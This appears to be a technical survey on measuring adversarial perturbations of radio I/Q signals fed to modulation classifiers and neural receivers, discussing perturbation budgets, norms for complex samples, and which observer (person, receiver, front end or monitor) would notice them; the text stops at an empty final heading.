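# Measuring adversarial perturbations of radio signals and judging whether a receiver would notice them

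## Radio signals as model inputs, and what a perturbation budget limits

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, deliberately chosen to make the model err. Researchers first described such perturbations in photographs, where "small" meant too faint for a person to see. Models that process radio signals have the same weakness, including software that identifies the type of transmission an antenna has received. People don't inspect radio signals the way they look at photographs, so the limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget, needs a different justification. Setting the budget requires some knowledge of how a radio signal reaches the model and what the numbers in the signal represent.

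### From bits to samples

A digital transmitter sends bits by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a sine wave called the carrier. The receiver compares the incoming voltage with a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency, and an analog-to-digital converter records both results at regular intervals. The cosine part is the in-phase component I, and the sine part is the quadrature component Q. Each pair forms one I/Q sample, a complex number r[n] = I[n] + jQ[n], where n counts the samples and j is the square root of −1. The magnitude of r[n] gives the wave's amplitude at that instant, and its angle gives the phase. Most models take the I and Q values as two rows of real numbers. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) used this layout for an early neural network that worked on raw radio samples.

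A modulation scheme is the rule that turns bits into a wave. Many schemes map a few bits at a time to a symbol, which is one complex number from a fixed set. The plot of this set on the I/Q plane is called a constellation. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) has two opposite points and carries one bit per symbol. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) has four points of equal amplitude, 90 degrees apart, and carries two bits per symbol. Quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) varies amplitude as well as phase. 16QAM carries four bits per symbol and 64QAM carries six. At equal average power, the points of a larger constellation are closer together, so a smaller disturbance can make a receiver mistake one symbol for another. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Wi-Fi and satellite links among the uses of phase-shift keying, and 4G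 and 5G mobile networks among the uses of QAM.

A transmitter that jumped abruptly from symbol to symbol would spread power over a wide range of frequencies. Pulse shaping prevents this by sending each symbol as a smooth pulse several samples long. O'Shea and colleagues used a common shape, the root-raised cosine, with about 8 samples per symbol and an excess bandwidth of 0.35, so the signal's bandwidth is 1.35 times the symbol rate. Neighbouring pulses overlap, so most samples do not fall on a constellation point.

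The receiver separates the overlapping symbols with a matched filter, which has the same shape as the transmitted pulse. Sliding the filter along the signal produces a peak wherever it lines up with a symbol. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) simulated the usual steps of applying the matched filter, keeping one sample per symbol, and decoding those samples into bits. A modulation classifier working on raw I/Q data skips these steps, so a perturbation can reach it in a form that an ordinary receiver's filtering and sampling would change before decoding.

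### Noise and decibels

The simplest model of reception is r = c·s + n, where r is the received signal, s the transmitted signal, c a constant gain and n the noise. Thermal noise is approximately white (equal power at all frequencies) and Gaussian (normally distributed values). Real reception also distorts the signal in other ways, so O'Shea and colleagues add drifting oscillators, drifting sample clocks and echoes from buildings and vehicles.

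The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power, where power means the average squared magnitude of the samples. Engineers usually state it in decibels (dB), calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Equal powers give 0 dB, a tenfold ratio gives 10 dB, and a hundredfold ratio gives 20 dB. At −20 dB, the noise has a hundred times the power of the signal.

An SNR figure means little without a bandwidth, because white noise fills the whole sampled band while the signal fills only part of it. Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026), in *CorteXforge*, measured power inside the band that the signal was expected to occupy, once during the transmission and once with noise alone. They then computed

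SNR = 10 log₁₀[(P_S+N − P_N) / P_N],

where P_S+N is the power with the signal present and P_N the power of the noise alone. Take a signal with 8 samples per symbol and an excess bandwidth of 0.35. It occupies about 17% of the sampled band, so its SNR comes out nearly 8 dB higher when only the noise inside that part counts. The matched filter exploits the same fact. In white noise, at 8 samples per symbol, it delivers symbols whose SNR is eight times the SNR of the raw samples.

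### What models do with the samples

Most of the radio work on adversarial perturbations began with modulation classification. The model takes a short stretch of samples and outputs the name of a modulation scheme, such as QPSK or 16QAM. Huang and colleagues describe its use in finding sources of interference, managing shared spectrum and preparing an unknown signal for demodulation. Some mistakes are unavoidable even without an adversary. At an SNR of 18 dB, the network of O'Shea and colleagues still mistook some 8PSK signals for QPSK. 8PSK uses eight phases, which include the four QPSK points, and a short burst may happen to use only those four. A robustness test therefore has to report accuracy on both clean and perturbed signals.

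Transmitter identification means determining which device sent a signal, using small hardware imperfections that differ between units of the same type. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Radio-FM*, trained a general-purpose model on unlabelled I/Q data and then adapted it to 15 benchmarks. The largest version of the model reached about 92% accuracy among 150 Wi-Fi transmitters and 99% among 100 aircraft. Zhou and colleagues removed the part of each aircraft message that contains the aircraft's address, so the model could not use the address to identify the aircraft.

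Neural receivers recover the message itself, so their errors are lost bits or blocks of data rather than the wrong labels a classifier produces. A conventional receiver uses separate stages to estimate how the channel has distorted the signal, correct the distortion (equalization) and convert symbols into bit estimates (demapping). A neural receiver learns these stages jointly. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) studied two neural receivers, DeepRx and the Sionna NeuralReceiver, in a simulated 5G link. Each took a grid of 3,584 complex values, covering two antennas, 14 time slots and 128 frequencies, and passed a confidence value for each bit to an error-correcting decoder.

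### RML2016.10a and its successors

O'Shea and West (2016) introduced RML2016.10a, the early standard dataset for modulation classification, in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*. They modulated the works of Shakespeare for the digital schemes and a podcast for the analog ones, then passed the signals through a simulated channel with noise, fading and clock errors. The dataset has 220,000 examples, 1,000 for each combination of 11 modulations and 20 SNR levels. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) used it to study perturbations in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* because the data and a matching classifier were public.

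The dataset is still in use after ten years, mostly alongside larger ones. Zhou and colleagues kept it among their 15 benchmarks. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) and *HFEMCNet* (2026), which presents a compact classifier, both paired it with RML2018.01A, which has longer examples and more modulations. Boegner, Gulati and colleagues, in *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, argued that existing datasets lacked variety and built Sig53, with 5 million synthetic examples in 53 classes. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Joint Wireless Signal Enhancement and Recognition* (2025) used RML22, a revision of the 2016 data with more realistic parameters and only 2 samples per symbol.

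| Dataset | Modulations | Complex samples per example | SNR range | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RML2016.10a | 11 | 128 | −20 to 18 dB | 220,000 |
| RML2018.01A | 24 | 1,024 | −20 to 30 dB | over 2.5 million |
| ModForge | 24 | 1,024 | −20 to 30 dB | 2,970,079 |

Joly and colleagues recorded the ModForge dataset over the air with real radios in a shielded room. They trained a network on RML2018.01A, which they class as synthetic (*HFEMCNet* describes it as partly recorded), and tested it on ModForge without retraining. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 23.2%, although both datasets contain the same 24 modulations. Accuracy on the recordings did not rise steadily with SNR, which suggests that noise was not the main cause. A classifier can therefore lose most of its accuracy without any adversary, and robustness measured only on simulated data may not carry over to a deployed radio.

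### Adversarial examples and the budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a classifier f, they looked for the smallest perturbation δ that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The double bars denote a norm, a single number for the size of a list of values. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, and other norms weigh the entries differently. In many later studies, researchers instead fix a limit ε in advance and examine how much damage any perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε can do. This limit is called a norm-bounded budget, and Saini and colleagues define theirs for neural receivers this way.

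Random noise is a poor guide to what such a perturbation can do. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the noisy digits, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, less than a two-hundredth of the power, left none classified correctly.

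*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of how small changes to a model's inputs can add up to a large change in its output. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input changes by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. With many inputs, this increase can be large even though no input changes by more than ε, whereas random changes would mostly cancel out.

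Flowers and colleagues found a matching pattern in radio. They trained copies of one modulation classifier on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. On nearly clean signals, the 512-sample version was the most accurate. Once the perturbation's power was within 15 dB of the signal's, the order reversed and the 128-sample version was the most accurate. The same power ratio did more harm to the longer input, so a budget needs to be stated together with the input length.

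### Why the image limit does not carry over

Image research uses the bound as a proxy for human perception. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) says most work in the field implicitly assumes that a person will not see a change if its norm is small enough. This assumption is doubtful even for images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) used the three most common norms but acknowledged that none measures perceptual similarity perfectly. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared p-norms with people's judgments and found that none fitted. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used such norms, half of them because other papers had. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the counterexample of a slight image rotation, which is almost invisible but can be large in norm.

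Image researchers could check the norm against what a human viewer notices, but I/Q samples allow no such check. O'Shea and colleagues plotted one clear example of each modulation and noted that even an expert could not readily tell all of them apart by eye. If people cannot reliably distinguish modulation schemes in a plot, their failure to spot a perturbation there is weak evidence that it is harmless or hidden.

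Pixels also differ from radio samples in having a fixed range, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to justify a limit on perturbations without relying on what people can see. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so they argued that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. In their best-known example, a photograph of a panda, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after conversion to the network's scale. A radio's converter also has finite precision, but the amplitude of a received signal depends on distance and receiver gain, and many systems rescale the signal before the model runs. Flowers and colleagues therefore limited the perturbation's power relative to the signal's, arguing that absolute values matter less in wireless communication. Their perturbation needed an ε of about 0.079 to push a classifier's accuracy below random guessing,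 about eleven times the panda figure. They warned against comparing the two directly because the task and the number of inputs were so different.

Image rotation also has a close radio equivalent. An unknown phase offset rotates every I/Q sample by the same angle, which receivers routinely estimate and undo. A 10-degree rotation changes each sample by about 17% of its magnitude, so the perturbation has about 3% of the signal's power. This is sizeable when measured by the norm, but it doesn't affect a receiver that corrects phase.

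Sadeghi and Larsson proposed replacing the human viewer with the receiver, so that a perturbation counts as imperceptible if the receiver does not notice it. They compared the perturbation's power with that of the noise and of the signal. Flowers and colleagues instead used the bit error rate, the share of bits received wrongly, as the counterpart to human perception of images. The two proposals are not equivalent, because a perturbation weaker than the noise may still cause bit errors, and a stronger one may cause none. The choice between them depends on who or what is supposed not to notice the perturbation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) made a similar demand of image research. It judged the security case for the usual small-perturbation rules to be weak and asked anyone claiming a security benefit to model the actual threat.

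### The running example

For a short QPSK burst x, the model's input is x + δ + n, where δ is the perturbation and n is white Gaussian noise.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Length | 128 complex samples |
| Samples per symbol | 8 (16 symbols, 32 bits) |
| Average signal power | 1 |
| Noise power | 0.1 |
| SNR | 10 dB |
| Perturbation power | 0.01, one hundredth of the signal power |

Each power is the squared magnitude averaged over the 128 complex samples, and the noise power covers the whole sampled band. The length and the number of samples per symbol match RML2016.10a, but the scale differs. O'Shea and West scaled each stored example to a total energy of 1, so its average power is 1/128, or about 0.008. A perturbation of power 0.01 added to those values without rescaling would be stronger than the signal and noise combined.

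## Deciding who must not notice the change

Whether the perturbation in this example is imperceptible depends on who or what examines the burst. A person looking at a plot, a radio decoding the message and a program searching for tampering have different information and would detect different changes. A claim that a perturbation is imperceptible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the observer.

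Audio research has the same problem. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that imperceptibility in audio is a proxy for being hard to detect, "if only to a human observer". Two objections to this proxy also apply to radio. Listeners differ in expertise and equipment, and the researchers found that volume and concentration affected what they themselves could hear. A defender can also use software to search for clues outside human hearing, such as anomalies in the spectrum.

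### Four candidate observers

A person can look for a perturbation in a plot of I and Q values, a reconstructed carrier wave or a spectrogram, which shows power by time and frequency. Whether they notice it depends heavily on what the plot shows. Flowers and colleagues plotted a BPSK signal with a perturbation of one tenth of the signal's power. BPSK puts the whole signal in the I samples, so the Q samples showed the perturbation almost alone. Its box-like shape was easy to identify there but harder to make out in the I samples.

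The intended receiver notices a perturbation when the message arrives with errors. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (Hameed, György and Gündüz, 2019) explicitly chooses this observer. A transmitter alters its own signal to stop an intruder from identifying the modulation scheme, and the intended receiver must still decode the message without being told about the alteration. Hameed and colleagues write that they are "not concerned with the visual similarity" of the two signals. They limit the perturbation to keep the receiver's bit error rate low, the same quantity that Flowers and colleagues chose.

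The attacked model's front end is the hardware and software between the antenna and the model's input, including filters, the analog-to-digital converter and any rescaling. It does not detect perturbations, but it can remove or distort them, so "unnoticed" here means that a perturbation survives the front end and still causes an error. Flowers and colleagues point out that filters reject energy outside the signal's band and that the converter's limited precision may restrict a perturbation to coarse steps.

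A monitor is a program or person whose job is to detect tampering. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues did early work on this in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (2019). They proposed two statistical tests, according to *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021). One uses the ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power, and the other uses the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the possible modulations. A perturbation can pass one test and fail the other, so a claim about a monitor has to specify which test the monitor uses.

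### Three places a perturbation can enter

Flowers and colleagues consider an eavesdropper that runs a modulation classifier on a transmission meant for someone else. They distinguish three places where a perturbation aimed at that classifier can enter. The entry point determines which observers are present and who bears the perturbation's drawbacks.

With direct access, the attacker changes the numbers at the classifier's input. The intended receiver still gets the clean signal, so the communicating parties lose neither bits nor transmit power. The perturbation enters after the front end, which therefore cannot filter it out. Only a monitor inside the eavesdropper's system or someone who inspects the stored samples could notice the change. The attack harms the eavesdropper, which gets a wrong label. Flowers and colleagues consider this case useful for finding a classifier's worst-case weakness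 but less realistic, because it assumes that someone has already compromised the eavesdropper's signal processing. They place the experiments of Sadeghi and Larsson in this category.

Saini and colleagues make a similar simplification for neural receivers by adding the perturbation directly to the signal at the receiver's antennas. A real jammer would have to transmit through its own radio channel, which would restrict the perturbations that could arrive. The receiver might also be able to estimate that channel. They therefore describe their results as a vulnerability of the receiver model rather than a practical over-the-air attack. The attacked model is also the intended receiver, so the decoding errors occur in the victim itself.

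A perturbation added at the transmitter, which Flowers and colleagues call "self protect", travels with the signal to everyone in range, so all four observers can be present. It stays aligned with the signal, but noise and receiver processing change it. It may cause the intended receiver to make more bit errors, and it also uses transmit power. Hameed and colleagues scale the perturbed signal down to meet a fixed power limit, which leaves less power for the message. In the running example, this loss is only about 1% if the perturbation is uncorrelated with the signal. Hameed and colleagues also show that sending data at a lower rate can reduce the bit errors, so some of the harm may appear as a slower link instead.

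In the third option, which Flowers and colleagues call "cover", a separate device transmits the perturbation, and the two signals combine at the eavesdropper's antenna. One device could protect several small transmitters that have no power to spare. But it can't align its perturbation exactly with their signals, so the perturbation has to work at any time shift.

The second device supplies the transmit power, but the perturbation may still interfere with reception if it reaches the intended receiver. *How to Make 5G Communications "Invisible"* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) describes a cooperative jammer that tries to make an eavesdropper's classifier label a real transmission as noise, subject to limits on the receiver's bit error rate and the jammer's power. A directional antenna could reduce the interference by aiming the perturbation at the eavesdropper, but a monitor with several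 antennas might detect energy arriving from a second direction.

Some systems can be attacked even earlier in the chain. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026) studies semantic communication, in which neural networks transmit an image in a form that preserves its content without reproducing every bit. An attacker can alter the image before encoding or add a waveform during transmission. A person may well look at the altered image, so human perception is a sensible criterion for it, but is of little use for judging the waveform. For the waveform, *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* defines one power ratio at the transmitters and another at the receiver, because the signal and the perturbation travel through different channels. A budget should therefore state both where the perturbation enters and where it was measured.

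### Silent errors and failed blocks

A modulation classifier's mistake can go unnoticed. If the classifier labels a QPSK signal as 8PSK, the eavesdropper sees a valid label and has no correct answer to compare it with. The eavesdropper may notice the mistake only when a later stage uses the label to demodulate the signal and produces nonsense. If the label is only used to count signals in the area, the eavesdropper may never notice.

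Neural receivers usually have a check on their output. In 5G, each block of data carries a checksum, and the receiver can request the block again if the checksum fails. A perturbation that makes the receiver fail therefore produces failed checksums. At equal power, Saini and colleagues' improved perturbations produced block error rates one to four orders of magnitude higher than a standard method did. An operator would notice losses on that scale, however small the change to the samples.

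A receiver that notices failed blocks may not know the cause, since fading and ordinary interference also destroy blocks. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) isolates the attack's effect in simulation by subtracting the block error rate of the same system, in the same channel conditions, without the attack. A receiver in the field can't make this comparison because it never gets the unperturbed signal. It can only compare its losses with what it expects from the link, so an unexplained loss is more suspicious on a good link than on a poor one. In the simulations where the channel added only noise, the attacks stood out most when the signal was strong and the clean system made almost no errors.

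A researcher who calls a perturbation of a neural receiver imperceptible should say whether the receiver fails to detect the harm or detects the harm but not its cause. If the perturbation achieves its aim, the receiver will detect the harm.

### Measuring what a monitor detects

Bahramali and colleagues use "undetectable" in a statistical sense, meaning that an observer cannot distinguish the perturbation from the noise expected in the channel. They tested this with a discriminator, a neural network trained to separate perturbations from Gaussian noise. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of perturbations caught, was 0.99 at first. Training the perturbations to resemble Gaussian noise lowered the score to 0.6, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and weakened the attack only slightly.

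This is better evidence than a plot because it measures an observer's performance, but it covers only one clue. Repetition and failed blocks can also reveal a perturbation. Bahramali and colleagues showed that a receiver can learn a fixed, repeated perturbation from pilot signals, whose content is known in advance, and subtract it. They also tested an autoencoder system, which uses neural networks as both transmitter and receiver. A perturbation with a quarter of the signal's power raised the block error rate by four orders of magnitude, even after defensive training. A perturbation can therefore resemble ordinary noise and still have obvious effects.

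A monitor could also add noise to a signal and check whether the classifier's label changes. Flowers and colleagues tried this on individual examples. With added noise at half the perturbation's power, the classifier on average returned to the correct label for a BPSK example. For a QPSK example, the classifier became more sensitive to noise but did not recover the correct label, and the 8PSK and 16QAM examples showed no such effect. A monitor relying on this test would therefore miss perturbations of some modulations.

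An F1 score also doesn't show the false-alarm rate. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (2026) uses receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, although it studies hiding a countermeasure from a jammer, not adversarial perturbations. The researchers trained classifiers on 5,000 examples per class and tested them on 1,500. They set the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of ordinary QPSK symbols would trigger it, counted how many altered signals exceeded it, and repeated this for many thresholds to produce each curve. The classifiers' curves stayed close to that of random guessing.

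The false-alarm rate matters because most signals are clean. A monitor that checks 1,000 bursts per second with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises about ten false alarms every second, and an operator would soon ignore it.

Whether a monitor can detect a perturbation also depends on how much data it has. In the running example, suppose the monitor measures only average power. A perturbation uncorrelated with the signal and noise raises the expected power from 1.10 to 1.11. Noise alone moves the measured power of a 128-sample burst by about 0.04 (one standard deviation), so the monitor can learn almost nothing from a single burst. Averaging a few hundred bursts could reveal the difference, provided that the signal level and receiver gain stayed constant. A claim that a perturbation is undetectable should therefore state how many samples the monitor may use.

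### Comparing waveforms by eye

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the clearest example of a visual criterion for radio signals in *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition*. They perturbed RML2016.10a signals at an SNR of 10 dB, changing each I and Q value by at most ε. They then reconstructed the carrier wave as S(t) = I cos(2πft) + Q sin(2πft), where f is the carrier frequency, and plotted 128-sample windows of the original and perturbed waves in different colours.

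At ε = 0.001 the two curves looked alike, whether the attacker knew the classifier fully or worked from a substitute. At ε = 0.002 the amplitude differed slightly, with small peaks and distortions that resembled noise. Lin and colleagues considered 0.002 "sufficient" for an attack but called 0.001 optimal, reasoning that a more visible change is more likely to prompt detection and defence. At 0.001, an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier still reduced its accuracy by 50%.

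Such a plot takes little time and can expose gross distortion, so it is worth looking at a few waveforms before running longer tests. The plot would catch the scaling mistake described earlier, in which a perturbation of power 0.01 swamps the stored RML2016.10a signal. It can also reveal clipped peaks or a perturbation applied to only part of the burst.

Using the plot to set a budget is harder to defend. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual-Domain Constraints* that noise and interference affect the waveform a receiver observes, so changes in that waveform cannot accurately quantify concealment. They propose measuring the perturbation's relative power after filtering instead.

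The numbers behind the plots support their objection. At the dataset's original scale, changing every I and Q value by 0.001 adds a perturbation with about 1/4,000 of the signal's power, and changing them by 0.002 adds one with about 1/1,000. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the noise has about a tenth of the signal's power, roughly a hundred times as much as the larger perturbation. The larger change was visible because the plot showed the perturbed signal beside a clean copy with identical noise, which a receiver doesn't have. The visual test is stricter than necessary in this respect, but it doesn't cover clues that a monitor could find in the spectrum or over many bursts. Comparing two values of ε without counting how often viewers answered correctly also doesn't establish a threshold for human vision.

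*White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2023) also shows clean and perturbed spectrograms that are barely distinguishable, but concludes instead that an objective metric is needed. It reports the perturbation's power relative to the signal and the attack's success rate. Still, the habit of judging by eye persists. Wen and colleagues object to visual inspection but count "better concealment visually" among their method's strengths.

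### Loose uses in recent papers

*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) still uses definitions from image research. It describes a perturbation of a modulation classifier's input as "imperceptible to humans", although no human takes part in the classification. One of its formulas also requires every value of the perturbed input to lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. Raw I/Q values are often negative, so the condition makes sense for them only after rescaling.

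In *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the observer is the attacked model itself. Chen and colleagues call the perturbation "imperceptible to the neural network" and set a "maximum imperceptible perturbation", but they also require the network's output to change. A network whose output changes has responded to the perturbation, so "imperceptible" can only mean that the change is small by the chosen distance measure.

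*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also refers to "imperceptible small perturbations" without naming an observer. Liu and colleagues train a comparison classifier on signals at 10 dB, with perturbations of up to 0.16 per value. This limit, ε, is 160 times the one Lin and colleagues preferred, but the two papers use different datasets, and a raw ε means little without the signal's scale. Liu and colleagues also repeat the condition that values lie between 0 and 1.

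Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in the subtitle of *Intelligent Disruption*, which refers to "undetectable attacks". They worry that interference from several attackers might alert a receiver, and they control transmit power to reduce that interference. Their evidence consists of plotted waveforms and the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked signals. By that measure, their method changes the signal less than five alternatives do, but a smaller change may still be easy to detect, and they report no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They also want the perturbation to be imperceptible at the targeted receiver, yet they count an attack as successful only if that receiver decodes the wrong message.

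A claim of this kind becomes testable once it names one of the observers below and reports the corresponding quantity.

| Observer | Criterion for "not noticed" | Measurable quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Person viewing a plot | Cannot tell perturbed signals from clean ones | Share of correct answers in a blind comparison, with the type of plot stated |
| Intended receiver | Still recovers the message | Increase in bit or block error rate over the clean signal at the same SNR |
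| Attacked model's front end | Does not remove the perturbation or its effect | Perturbation power after the front end, and the model's accuracy on its output |
| Monitor | Cannot separate perturbed signals from ordinary ones | Detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate and number of samples |

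## Choosing a norm for complex samples

A perturbation budget needs a norm, which reduces a long list of complex changes to a single size. Each entry of the perturbation is δ[n] = a[n] + jb[n], where a[n] is the change to the I value and b[n] the change to the Q value, for n from 1 to N. In an image, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. For complex samples, it can mean either the largest change to any I or Q value, or the largest magnitude |δ[n]| = √(a[n]² + b[n]²). For the same limit ε, the first definition allows up to twice the power of the second.

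### What each norm limits

- ℓ2 norm: √(Σ |δ[n]|²)
- ℓ∞ over I and Q values: the largest of all the |a[n]| and |b[n]|
- ℓ∞ over magnitudes: the largest |δ[n]|
- ℓ1 norm: Σ |δ[n]|
- ℓ0 "norm" (strictly a count): the number of samples where δ[n] is not zero

The square of the ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's energy, and dividing that by the number of complex samples, N, gives its average power. The energy is the same whether the input is treated as 128 complex numbers or, as in Sadeghi and Larsson, as 256 real ones. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) call the limit ‖δ‖₂² ≤ P_max a power budget, but it limits the perturbation's total energy. The same P_max therefore allows a 1,024-sample perturbation only an eighth of the average power it allows a 128-sample one.

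The ℓ∞ norm over I and Q values limits the peak in each component, which suits hardware that handles the components separately, such as a pair of analog-to-digital converters, each with a fixed range. The ℓ∞ norm over sample magnitudes limits the peak envelope, the highest amplitude the perturbation's carrier wave reaches, which matters for a transmitter's power amplifier.

The ℓ0 count limits how many samples change but not by how much. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) connects it with physical faults in a chip, where altering a single bit can be enough for a successful attack. Over the air the count is less useful, because a receiver's filters spread a one-sample spike over its neighbours before it reaches the model. The ℓ1 norm adds up amplitudes. It has no direct physical meaning here, and researchers mostly use it as a substitute for ℓ0 that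 is easier to optimize.

The running example shows how much the measures can differ. Both perturbations below have an average power of 0.01. One changes every I and Q value by the same amount, and the other changes only the I value of one sample.

| Measure | Spread evenly | In one sample |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| ℓ∞ over I and Q values | 0.0707 | 1.13 |
| ℓ∞ over magnitudes | 0.1 | 1.13 |
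| ℓ1 | 12.8 | 1.13 |
| ℓ0 | 128 | 1 |

### Which limits survive an unknown phase

A separate transmitter has its own oscillator, so its perturbation reaches the receiver rotated by an unknown angle θ relative to the signal. Bahramali and colleagues model this by drawing a random θ for each perturbation and multiplying every δ[n] by e^{jθ} after applying the power limit.

Since |e^{jθ}| = 1, each sample keeps its magnitude. Any measure that depends only on the magnitudes is therefore unchanged, including all the norms above except ℓ∞ over I and Q values. The same holds if θ drifts from sample to sample, as it does when the two oscillators run at slightly different frequencies.

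A limit on I and Q values confines each perturbation sample to a square with sides of 2ε. Rotating a sample at a corner of the square moves it outside unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. A 45-degree rotation, for example, can move (ε, ε) to (√2ε, 0). Averaged over all angles, the larger component of a rotated corner point is 4/π times ε, about 27% over the limit. The ℓ1 and ℓ0 measures also change under rotation if a researcher computes them over 256 real values instead of 128 magnitudes. Under ℓ0, a change to I alone counts as one altered value before a rotation and usually as two afterwards.

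The square formed by limiting I and Q separately to ±ε also allows twice as much power along its diagonals as along the I and Q axes. Nothing in radio justifies this difference when the phase is unknown. The largest region inside the square that stays the same under every rotation is the disc of radius ε, and limiting each sample's perturbation to that disc is the same as using ℓ∞ over magnitudes. Separate limits on I and Q make sense only where the phase is fixed, such as at the model's input.

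### Why sign-based perturbations look like boxes

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images, moves every input value up or down by exactly ε, whichever direction raises the model's error. For I/Q data, each sample of the perturbation is therefore one of the four points (±ε, ±ε). Flowers and colleagues use this to calculate the perturbation's average power, which is 2ε² because every sample has magnitude √2ε. Each component jumps between +ε and −ε over time, which explains the box shape in their BPSK plot.

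An ℓ∞ budget tends to produce perturbations at the corners of the square, even with attacks other than FGSM. *Square Attack* (2019), a study of a gradient-free random-search attack on images, reports that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have every component at ±ε. The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues predicts this.

On a plot of I against Q, such a perturbation forms four tight clusters, like a QPSK constellation with one symbol per sample. A monitor would rarely see these clusters clearly, because it receives the perturbation combined with the signal and noise. In the running example, the noise in each component has a standard deviation of 0.22, about three times the ε of 0.0707.

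*Perturbing the Phase* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026) gives a phase-neutral alternative by defining the sign of a complex number as the number divided by its magnitude. A step of size ε then moves each sample to a point on a circle of radius ε around its original value, and rotating the gradient rotates the step by the same angle. The perturbation's power is ε², half that of the corner version for the same ε.

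The name of an attack doesn't reliably identify its norm. *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calls a perturbation with an ℓ2 limit FGSM. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats smaller steps and brings the result back within the budget. Their algorithm is specified with a limit in a general p-norm, but it clips to a fixed interval, which enforces a box constraint. A paper should therefore give the formula for its norm.

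### Energy and peaks

The ℓ2 norm does not measure how the energy is distributed across samples. In the running example, ‖δ‖₂² = 128 × 0.01 = 1.28. Spreading this energy evenly changes each I and Q value by 0.0707, well below the noise. Concentrating it in one sample makes a spike of amplitude 1.13, larger than the signal's own root-mean-square amplitude of 1. If a monitor decodes the message and subtracts the signal, noise alone would produce a spike that high in only about one burst in 2,800. A detector that looks for peaks would therefore catch the spike, even though both perturbations have the same ℓ2 norm.

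The remedy is to limit the peak magnitude as well. If the total energy is at most E and no sample's magnitude may exceed A, a perturbation that uses the full energy must occupy at least E/A² samples.

| Peak limit A | Fewest samples that can hold an energy of 1.28 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 128 |
| 0.2 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 15 |
| 1.13 | 1 |

If the peak limit is below 0.1, no perturbation can reach the energy limit, so the peak limit alone sets the budget. A peak limit of 0.2 rules out spikes but still allows a wide range of perturbations. The peak limit should be based on something concrete, such as the range of a converter or the threshold of a known peak detector.

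Image research supports limiting both the number of values changed and the size of each change, but a fixed size limit may not be enough. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), perturbations limited only by ℓ0 altered the fewest pixels but were the easiest to recognize. Capping the change to each pixel helped, but some changes still stood out against a uniform background. They became imperceptible only when the cap varied with the surroundings, allowing larger changes in busy areas. A radio burst with quiet gaps raises the same problem, since a perturbation hidden by a strong signal may be obvious in a gap.

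### When the norm misjudges harm

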